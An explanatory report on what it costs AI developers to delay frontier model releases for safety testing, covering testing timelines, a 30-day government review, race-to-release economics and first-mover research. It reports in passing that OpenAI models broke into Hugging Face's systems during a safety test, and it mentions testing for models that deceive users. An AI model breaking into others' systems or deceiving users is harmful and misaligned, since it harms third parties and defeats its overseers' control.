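# What it costs an AI developer to delay a frontier model for safety testing

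## What a release delay is and how its cost is counted

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available when its developer releases it, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. Before companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release a frontier model, they test it for dangerous abilities (such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons), misbehaviour such as deceiving users, and weak safeguards. This pre-release testing has taken from a few days to about six months.

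A finished model earns nothing from customers while it is being tested, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. Estimates can easily overstate the cost of this delay by counting every day of testing as a day lost, even though the model may not have been ready to sell anyway, or by counting all the revenue the new model would have brought in, even though the older one is still selling.

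### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model, which teaches it to predict text from an enormous body of examples. The result is hard to use, so they train it further. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, listed the steps of this second round in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: staff collect prompts and good sample answers, train the model on them, collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and use those judgements to reward the model in further training. People then evaluate the trained model. Leike estimated that the whole sequence took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

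Once the developer has a version close to the one it will sell, product teams work on its speed, its price and the apps around it, while safety teams test it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model first goes through automated evaluations. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model is capable enough to be dangerous. To judge whether it is, staff also weigh slower evidence, such as red-teaming (experts trying to make the model misbehave) and studies by outside organisations. If the risk is still too high with safeguards in place, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

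Much of the safety work can happen alongside product work. Automated evaluations can start on earlier versions of the model, and engineers can build safeguards while training continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment testing in an internal deployment stage, when the company's staff use the model but customers do not yet have it. Some checks don't affect the launch date because they happen after release. For example, OpenAI relies mainly on post-release monitoring for the use of models in influence operations.

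Checks are most likely to delay a launch when they need the final version of the model with its safeguards in place, or when they depend on outsiders. Repairs also add delay, since a developer that finds a serious fault has to fix it and test again.

The release delay is how much later a developer starts selling a model because of safety testing. If product work ends on day *P*, and testing, including any repairs it prompts, ends on day *S*, the delay is *S* − *P*, or zero if testing finishes first. For example, if both start on the same day, and product work takes eight weeks and testing takes ten, the delay is two weeks.

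More computing power shortens some tests and hardly affects others. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to attack its own model before the general launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it first offered only as a limited preview. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, so this would take about three days on, say, 10,000 chips. OpenAI also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers, which are much harder to shorten.

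### How long testing has taken

The best-known figures come from an April 2025 Financial Times report. As summarized in Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*, the report cites eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that the time allowed had shrunk from six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for some testers of o3, a 2025 model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* makes the same comparison and adds that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

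The figure of "less than a week" describes the experience of some testers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, had three weeks with o3, so testing as a whole lasted longer than that. METR got the extra time by testing an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was complete. Testing a checkpoint is a common way to avoid delaying a launch, but it makes the results less reliable. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the finished product. METR warned that a more thorough study would probably find more.

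Testing of GPT-4 took at most six months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A person familiar with the work recalled in the article that testers found dangerous capabilities only two months in, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them. Six months is an upper limit on the release delay, because product work and further training presumably filled part of that time.

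At the other extreme, a developer can set the launch date first and fit the testing into the time left. Windows Central reports a claim that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before its safety team had run the tests. This kind of scheduling eliminates the release delay, regardless of how it affects the quality of the tests.

By July 2026, many outside organisations had too little time to test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers described having days instead of weeks before a release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, so they couldn't use all of the time they had. More access would have let them test more without delaying the launch.

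Some evaluators would prefer to do safety testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable, badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests, well before customers use it. His example was a recent safety test during which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hobbhahn's reason is safety, but earlier testing would also leave less to do in the weeks before launch. The drawback for the developer is that a bad result could then stop the training run.

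### The government's 30 days

US officials were testing models before 2026 under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set the wait at up to 30 days. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for that long. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on a classified test of their skill at cyberattack and defence. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

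Thirty days was well below the 90 proposed in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some in the industry wanted about 14 days, according to CNN reporting cited in New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026).

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group that gets early access so that it can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. News accounts tend to describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but the public usually gets the model after the partners do. The delay to the open market can therefore run past 30 days in practice, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

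How much of this time adds to the release delay depends on what a developer can do meanwhile. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to be allowed to continue A/B testing during development, in which different users see different versions and the company compares the results. The White House reportedly agreed (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which helps product work continue. But sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By then, little product work remains to do during the wait. The company's own employees would also have only limited access to the model during the review. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt.

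The White House had not published the scheme by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot determine how it works in practice. A participating developer would probably face some delay, possibly more than a month if the partner phase is long, and less if it can prepare the launch during the review.

### What the cost consists of

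Leike's essay makes a useful first distinction between what a developer spends on making a model safe (researchers' time, computing, payments to human raters) and the time this work adds before release. Only the added time belongs to the cost of delay, because a developer pays its testers whether or not the launch slips. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* attributes 20 per cent extra computing during development to OpenAI's new safety monitoring. This is also an expense of safety work, since the company would bear it even if every model came out on time.

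The most obvious cost of delay is lost revenue. Each day of waiting has a commercial cost, as Leike puts it, if customers would have paid to use the model as it stood.

Some users also go to a rival during a delay. How many leave, and for how long, depends partly on switching cost, which is the money, effort or risk involved in changing suppliers. Leike judged it particularly low for customers who reach models through an API, the connection that lets one company's software call another company's model. Many customers also use several competing models or services at once, which is called multihoming. Low switching costs make customers easy to lose during a delay but also easy to win back afterwards. The loss would last longer if the market has a strong first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in market share or profit from entering first.

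A postponement can also lower a listed company's share price, or the price at which a private developer sells shares in its next funding round. Because a share price already reflects what investors expect the company to earn, adding the fall in market value to the lost revenue would count much of the same loss twice.

A delay can also leave computing capacity idle. A developer reserves chips to serve a new model's users and pays for them from an agreed date. If the model is late, the developer still pays the same amount but earns less from the chips, unless it can use them for research or existing products, which it usually can when computing is scarce.

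Finally, a delay may push back later models. Testers and engineers still working on one release cannot start on the next, and the developer has to wait longer to learn from how customers use the model. This is the hardest part to measure because nobody outside the company sees the schedule it would otherwise have kept.

### Gross and net, once and every time

Gross cost is everything the new model would have earned during the delay. Net cost subtracts what the older model still earns in its place. If a new model would have earned $10 million a day, and customers waiting for it keep spending $7 million a day on its predecessor, the gross cost is $10 million a day and the net cost is $3 million a day. Net cost is the better measure of what the developer loses. The two figures are close only when the developer has little to sell in the meantime, as with a first product or a model that can do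 a new kind of work.

A one-off delay does mostly temporary damage, while a testing period for every release sets the developer back for as long as the rule lasts. If a developer normally releases a model every four months, and one model is a month late but its successor arrives on schedule, the late model is the company's best product for three months instead of four. The damage ends there, apart from any customers who have left for good. If every model waits a month, each is still the company's best product for four months because its successor is late too, but for one month in every four the developer is selling an older model than it could have sold.

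An advantage of a standing delay is that the company can plan for it. Soon after the June order, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. A developer that allows for them can book its computing for the later date and avoid surprising its investors.

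Delaying a model's release is different from delaying its training. When a developer holds back a finished model, its researchers can usually keep building the next one, often using the unreleased model, though the limits on staff access during the government's review would restrict some of that use. If training stops, the researchers have no finished model to use, and everything planned after that training is delayed too.

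Safety checks have begun to affect this earlier stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, described new safeguards that were guiding the pace of the company's model development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the next month, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. A week lost at this stage may cost more than a week lost at the end, because it can delay several models instead of one. But it may cost nothing if the developer makes up the time before launch.

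## Three views of what a delay costs

How much a developer loses by testing for another month depends largely on what its customers and rivals do in that time. Some commentators think the loss is severe, because a developer earns much of a new model's revenue in the few months before competitors catch up. Others think a late developer can win customers back as soon as it releases something better. A third group, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that caution attracts staff and customers, which can offset some or all of the cost of a delay.

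Whether rivals also wait matters a great deal, because most of the fear about delay is a fear of being overtaken. In a lone delay, one developer waits while its rivals release on schedule. In a common delay, all competing developers wait equally long. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* compares a general slowdown to the yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake.

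### The few months in which a model pays for itself

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two new models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). Dean Ball, who had worked on the government's AI Action Plan, objected in his essay *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. Ball had announced on a podcast that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, so he had a stake in the matter (Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

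In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the essay, Ball writes that training a frontier model is enormously expensive. Developers recoup a significant part of that cost in the first few months after release, while the model is widely available and still among the best. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball concludes that every week of delay shortens the already brief period in which developers can break even.

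A short delay could eliminate most of the profit from a model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model cost $2 billion to train and brings in $150 million a week, after running costs, for the 16 weeks before a rival overtakes it. It earns $2.4 billion, which leaves a profit of $400 million. If testing takes up two of those weeks, earnings fall by an eighth, to $2.1 billion, but profit falls by three quarters, to $100 million. If testing takes up a third week, the developer doesn't recover the cost of training.

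In this example, each week of delay costs $150 million regardless of the training cost, which the developer has already paid. But expensive training makes the loss harder to bear, because the developer needs the income to pay for its next model. Besiroglu (2026) argues that to stay ahead, developers typically have to spend more on computing for the next model than they earn from existing ones. A developer that stops spending has only a very short time to make a profit.

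Frontier developers' thin profit margins give this argument some support. Customers might pay a great deal to keep access to the best model, but developers can't charge that much while rivals sell models of similar ability, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. The article reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of around $559 million, its first. Losing five days' revenue to a delay would have eliminated that profit if costs had stayed the same. In practice, some costs would fall, because serving fewer customers takes less computing.

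Ball's argument depends on rivals keeping to their own schedules. The profitable period ends when a competitor releases something better, so a developer that delays alone loses part of it. If its rivals delay by the same amount, the period starts and ends later but still lasts 16 weeks.

Ball also worried that developers would be allowed to serve too few customers. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to nearly the whole world. Nobody, he argued, would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 companies picked by the government. This cost comes from restricting access, so a few weeks of ordinary testing wouldn't cause it. It would matter if investors came to expect every strong new model to be limited to a short list of approved customers for a long time.

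### A race to release first

A standard way for economists to analyse this kind of pressure is a preemption game, in which two firms each choose when to release a product. Waiting makes the product better, but the firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the idea to frontier models.

In Qi's version, both firms start developing at the same time. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm a model does to society falls as its quality rises. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, where α is more than half, and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally. Qi attributes the first firm's advantage to switching costs, brand recognition and the software that other companies build around a model.

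A firm that releases at time *t* earns

profit = *e*^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × *s*

where *q*(*t*) is the quality of the model at release, *v* is what customers will pay for that quality, *s* is the firm's market share and *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar is worth for arriving later. Harm to society doesn't appear in the formula, so the firms ignore it.

This example uses Qi's sample formulas with made-up numbers. Each model closes half of the remaining gap to perfect quality every 12 weeks, and money loses half its value for every 12 weeks a firm waits for it. This very steep discount is meant to reflect a market where models age quickly. The first firm to release gets 60 per cent of the market. A firm with no rivals would release in week 12, when the market is worth the most, $100 million in this example. The table gives a firm's profit in millions of dollars.

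| Week of release | If first (60%) | If tied (50%) | If second (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 19 | 16 |
| 4 | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| 8 | 56 | 47 | 37 |
| 12 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 16 | 57 | 48 | 38 |

If both firms release in week 12, they earn $50 million each. But either firm could release in week 11 instead, with a product almost as good, and earn about $60 million. The other firm can anticipate this and plan for week 10, and so on. Firms stop gaining from an earlier release just after week 4, when releasing first earns $40 million, the same as waiting until week 12 and releasing second.

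Qi's conclusion that both firms release at this early date can't be quite right, because they would then tie and earn about $33 million each, and either could do better by waiting. More plausibly, one releases in week 4 and the other in week 12. Each then earns $40 million, when they could have earned $50 million each by agreeing to wait.

The timing of the earliest release depends heavily on the size of the first firm's advantage. The race pulls that release forward to less than two weeks after the start if the first firm gets a 75 per cent share, and to about nine weeks if it gets 51 per cent, so even a tiny advantage brings the release forward somewhat.

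Suppose, with the same numbers, that both firms are ready to release in week 12 and one decides to test for two more weeks. If the other releases on time, the cautious firm's profit falls from $50 million to about $39.5 million. If both wait, each loses only about $0.6 million, so in this example delaying alone costs a firm around 17 times as much as delaying together.

The cautious firm loses almost as much by releasing one day late as by releasing two weeks late, because its market share depends only on who released first. This seems unrealistic, since many real customers would hardly notice a one-day gap. The game also ends after a single release, so a firm that comes second never gets another chance, and neither firm has an older model to sell in the meantime. These simplifications all make a delay look worse than it is likely to be.

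Another of Qi's assumptions, that time spent on development makes a model both safer and more valuable to customers, works in the opposite direction. Some safety work does both, such as stopping a model from deleting a user's files. But customers may see no benefit from weeks spent checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In that case, the developer pays for the delay without getting a more attractive product.

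Qi also considers a mandatory waiting period, during which a firm may not improve the model it has submitted, and argues that this would backfire because firms would submit unfinished models sooner to keep their place in line. The profit formula doesn't seem to support this. An equal wait delays both firms' profits, which reduces the profit from every possible submission date by the same proportion, so neither firm has a new reason to submit sooner. A rule like the government's 30-day review should therefore cost a developer much less when it applies to all of its competitors.

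### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety rules take competitors into account. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined AI companies' safety frameworks for the research organisation GovAI. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will then require. Of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

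In practice, a company could lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said the company might do this if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and that it would then push for US regulation. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Microsoft and Amazon were much vaguer, mentioning only comparisons with models or tools that are already available.

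Anthropic and OpenAI justified these clauses by arguing that if a dangerous model is already on the market, stricter safeguards on a second one do little to protect the public. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies may also fear a competitive disadvantage, since safeguards cost money and take time, but this reason doesn't appear in any of the frameworks.

Such a clause offers a way out to a developer worried about a long delay that its rivals don't share. If the developer is still building safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them, it can decide that it needs less protection and release sooner. The clause may not shorten the delay, though, because the developer first has to show that the rival's model is as capable as it appears and that its safeguards really are weaker, which is difficult from outside. In 2025, Anthropic wasn't sure whether even its own Claude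 Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger protections.

The clauses also make each company's caution depend on that of the least careful company. Williams and colleagues warn that a single company could set off a sudden fall in standards, or that standards could slip gradually without anyone noticing.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. Kaplan was talking about safety, but Anthropic would have had less reason to drop the commitment if it had expected to lose little by delaying.

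### Each new model reopens the contest

The opposite view is based on how often the best model changes. A company that misses one launch can compete at the next, and customers who chose a rival in March can leave it in May. If customers switch to whichever model is best, releasing a better product a month later may cost little.

Suppose two developers would split a market worth $100 million a month equally if they released together, but one releases a month late and earns nothing in that month. If the early developer then keeps 60 per cent of the market, the late one earns $120 million over the first four months, including the one it missed, instead of the $200 million it would have earned by releasing on time. If the late model is better and takes 60 per cent as soon as it comes out, its developer earns $180 million over the same four months. After six months, five of them with its model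 on the market, it has earned as much as it would have by releasing on time, provided the model stays ahead for those five months.

Microsoft, a large buyer, has described behaving roughly this way. It had built a new business package around Anthropic's Claude Cowork, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then said in an interview that Microsoft was using its own "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Microsoft can run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in this harness and switch between them. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says this arrangement took a while to appear in Microsoft's products. A developer that releases late could still win a customer like this.

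Thompson, who writes about business strategy, is sceptical of the safety case for slowing AI progress, but he thinks slower progress would help the leading developers. Models have been improving so fast, he argues, that the companies need time to solve the problems this has created. He thinks Anthropic's Opus 4.5 became compelling in late 2025 because of changes to the harness of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as well as the model release itself. If he is right, a developer that uses a testing period to improve the product around its model can make up some of what it loses from the delay.

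Thompson's point about the harness can also support the case for speed. If a model works best inside its developer's own software, customers who have built their work around that software will find it harder to leave. Thompson argued earlier in 2026 that this would make OpenAI and Anthropic more profitable. He has become less sure since finding that he could build a harness himself, though with difficulty. Nadella's approach works best if the model and the harness are easy to separate.

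Others doubt that having the best model is worth so much. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that five, six or seven companies may soon be at the frontier, which would lower the price any of them can charge for access to a model. Profits would then go mostly to companies that build good products with the models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to sum up the case for going slower.

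A developer with six close rivals could still lose a lot by falling behind, even if it would earn little from a lead. Extra competitors lower the reward for being first, but they also give customers more places to go while a developer is testing. In Qi's analysis, each extra competitor makes the race worse by adding to the pressure to release early.

The effect of a delay also depends on its length. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly criticised the June restrictions but thought the first few weeks of a government review would set developers back very little, since they need that time for other things anyway and many releases feel rushed. He put the lead of American developers at roughly nine months, so a two-month review would leave them seven. He thought that was probably enough, but that regular delays of many months would be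 dangerous.

That estimate is for American developers as a group, so it gives little indication of what OpenAI would lose if it waited two months and Google did not.

### What caution can bring in

A release that goes badly wrong can cost a developer more than a delay, because customers may leave and the company may have to withdraw and rebuild the model. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and a serious failure would cost $2 billion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a failure by at least 2.5 percentage points, for instance from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

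This calculation includes only the developer's own losses. A cyberattack carried out with the help of its model might cost other people billions of dollars and the developer far less. Testing that protects only the public can therefore be well worth doing even when it is unprofitable for the developer. Liability and public anger narrow the gap between the developer's losses and the public's, since they make the developer pay for more of the harm it causes.

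Caution may also improve a company's reputation. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety could earn a "trust premium", attracting customers, partners and skilled staff. Such companies may also have more influence over future regulation and suffer less damage to their reputation if something goes wrong. These expectations are reasonable, but the GovAI brief gives no figures that a developer could compare with lost sales.

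Amodei has made the best-known argument of this kind, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company that benefits from adopting a responsible practice pushes its competitors to adopt it too. The main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The same thing sometimes happens with customers or the media.

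A safety practice could plausibly benefit a company commercially by helping it recruit, since a few strong researchers can make a large difference to the next model. But if the race to the top works as intended, every company will adopt the practice, and the company that started it will lose its recruiting advantage.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back an early version of Claude in 2022. He also thinks the race to the top works best for a company that is already leading, because competitors pay more attention to it. A company that delays too often may lose its lead, and competitors would then have less reason to copy it.

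Amodei's essay also proposes laws that would apply to all frontier developers, including rules on testing and limits on the pace of development. Evidently he doesn't expect reputation alone to keep standards high. He writes that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real" and that the race to the top is a way to counteract it.

### Whether one company's caution slows the others

A developer loses much less from a delay if its rivals respond by slowing down too. Three economists have argued that this can happen. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes their model, as does an earlier announcement by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work.

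*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that the result is a catastrophe. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed.

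A firm can change this by committing to go slower. Its rivals then feel less pressure to keep up, so they can also move resources to safety without falling as far behind. All the firms may end up better off, because the race is less likely to cause a catastrophe that would ruin them all. The commitment has to be credible, since a rival that expects the firm to speed up again has no reason to slow down.

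Beyond a certain number, firms in the model keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The researchers also found that when there are few firms, extra resources can reduce risk because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers another way to find such resources, by taking computing power from customers instead of from research on more capable models.

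The Chicago result applies only partly to an ordinary release. The firms in the model compete for a single enormous prize, and a catastrophe hurts all of them. When a developer delays a chatbot by three weeks, its rivals can often take its customers without sharing any danger. So they have much less reason to slow down, unless they think one company's accident would bring regulation or public hostility on the whole industry.

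In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why companies that would all like to slow down might fail to do so. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In one model, two firms keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good, and further progress risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops can still earn money from what it has already built, so each firm weighs the profit growth from continuing against the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent but carry a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the firm wants to stop, as long as its rival stops too.

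When each firm can see immediately what the other is doing, both stop. If a firm only finds out after a long lag, both may continue forever, because stopping alone brings no quick response. A firm that thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger, also has less reason to stop first. Somewhat better information can even make matters worse for a time, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

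This matters for release delays because outsiders can see that a model hasn't come out, but can't tell whether the developer is holding back a finished model for testing or the model isn't ready. Rivals can't easily reward caution they can't recognise. Anthropic has begun to use outside evaluators who work inside the company, and such evaluators could help by confirming that a delay is for testing. In Qi's analysis, too, voluntary promises can keep firms from rushing only if competitors can observe the promises and detect when someone breaks them.

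Events in July 2026 gave developers a reason to try coordinating a slowdown. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused its own training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, went further and called for coordination to slow down (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, coordination is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma once the danger is high enough, because each firm then prefers to stop if the other will.

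### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over whether companies that enter a market first keep their lead. In the preemption game, the size of that lasting advantage alone determines whether a firm releases its product after two weeks or waits nine. ChatGPT's head start in 2022 is the obvious case to examine, and older industries provide many more.

How fast buyers switch also matters. Quick switching should favour a developer that is late with a clearly better model, and do the most harm to one whose late model is only as good as those its rivals already sell. Ball's argument also depends on how long a model keeps earning well after release, which can be measured.

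A delay could cost a developer more or less than the sales it loses, depending on how investors react. A developer that spends more on its next model than it earns from its current one needs outside money, which would become more expensive if its valuation fell. But investors may punish a faulty release more than a late one, and they may hardly react to a short delay announced in advance.

The three views imply different outcomes for companies that held back a model. If delay is as expensive as Ball fears, a developer that waited several weeks in 2026 should have lost revenue or customers to rivals that kept selling. If a good product makes up for lateness, those losses should have mostly disappeared after the release. If caution helps a developer, the company should have ended up better off than if it had released earlier, which is much harder to establish because nobody can observe what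 an earlier release would have led to.

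## Do companies that enter a market first keep their lead?

Companies that enter a market first often hold a larger share of it than those that follow, sometimes for decades. The evidence that they also earn more or survive longer is weaker, and fast technological change tends to erode their advantage. Most of the research covers ordinary products such as detergent, razors and mobile phone service, where the first company often had the market to itself for years. A developer that spends three extra weeks on safety tests gives its rivals a much smaller head start.

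### What protects an early lead

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants routinely advised companies to enter markets first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's review of the research, *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), named three mechanisms that could make this good advice.

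The first company in a market may keep its lead by stopping others from copying its better technology, through patents, secrecy or long practice. It may also take scarce resources, such as the best shop sites, before its competitors can. Or its customers may stay because of switching costs, for instance after training their staff to use its product. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998).

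Other mechanisms favour the followers. They can free-ride on the pioneer's research and its work teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait to see which design people prefer. A change in technology gives them a new way into the market, and the pioneer may respond slowly because it has invested in the old technology or doesn't want to take sales from its existing product.

Copying an innovation can cost less than developing it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites 1981 research by Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent. They duplicated 60 per cent of such innovations within four years.

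AI developers have some of these protections, such as the software that business customers build around their models. But a rival that releases a month later can see which features customers liked and which safeguards failed.

### Studies that found a lasting advantage

Much of the early research used PIMS, a database in which companies described their own business units. Robinson and Fornell (1985) studied 371 consumer-goods businesses in it. Pioneers held 29 per cent of their markets on average, early followers 17 per cent and late entrants 12 per cent. Robinson (1988) found a similar pattern among 1,209 industrial-goods businesses, with shares of 29, 21 and 15 per cent. Golder and Tellis (1993) report both sets of figures in their survey of the evidence in *Pioneer Advantage*.

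In *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, Urban, Carter and colleagues (1986) analysed a different set of data, which covered 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer products. They checked their results on another 47 brands in 12 categories. The second brand to enter a market could expect 71 per cent as much market share as the first, and the third brand 58 per cent as much. In a market with three brands, the first would have about 44 per cent, the second 31 per cent and the third 25 per cent. With two brands, the split would be about 58 to 42, close to the 60 to 40 in the earlier example of two AI firms racing to release.

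The first company to enter a market can hold a larger share than later entrants even when its product is easy to copy. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a 1998 study of money market mutual funds in which the first fund of its type had an average share of 29.2 per cent, the second 19.2 per cent and the third 5.7 per cent.

None of these averages shows that being first caused the larger share. Companies with better engineers or more money may reach the market sooner and would have done well anyway. When Robinson and Fornell controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the remaining effect of being first was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That doesn't rule out an advantage, since entering early may have given some companies time to improve their quality.

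### The pioneers that disappeared

Golder and Tellis suspected that the databases left out many of the real pioneers. PIMS covered only businesses that still existed, and it relied on what their staff remembered or believed about events that could be decades old. So they used what people had written when each market was new, tracing about 500 brands in 50 product categories through 450 articles and 125 books.

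One of their examples shows how much hindsight can distort. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". A modern reader would probably assume these phrases described McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis could measure how the first company to sell the product had fared in 36 of the categories. Of these pioneers, 47 per cent had failed, meaning the original brand was no longer on sale in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, counting failures as zero, and only 4 of the 36 still led their market. Chux, for example, was the first disposable nappy when it went on sale in 1950, but Pampers, which arrived in 1961, became the leader. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years.

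These results are striking because the choice of categories favoured pioneers. Golder and Tellis took 12 of the 36 categories from a list of brands famous for leading their markets since 1923, and picked another 7 because they had well-known pioneers. But their definition of failure is harsh, since it includes a founder who made good profits for ten years and then closed the brand.

### Why the results differ

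Much of the gap between a 10 per cent share and a 29 per cent share comes from survivor bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from companies that lasted. Suppose ten companies each pioneer a different market. Five fail, and the other five each end up with 20 per cent of their market. The average share would be 20 per cent in a database of surviving companies, but 10 per cent with the failures included. Golder and Tellis's figures are almost the same as in this example, with an average share of 19 per cent for the pioneers that survived.

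Leaving out failures always makes pioneers' prospects look better than they are. Whether it also makes pioneers look better than followers depends on how many followers failed. Suppose the surviving followers in the example hold 15 per cent each. If half of all followers failed, the followers' average share, counting failures as zero, is 7.5 per cent, and pioneers are still ahead. If only a fifth failed, the followers' average is 12 per cent, and pioneers are behind.

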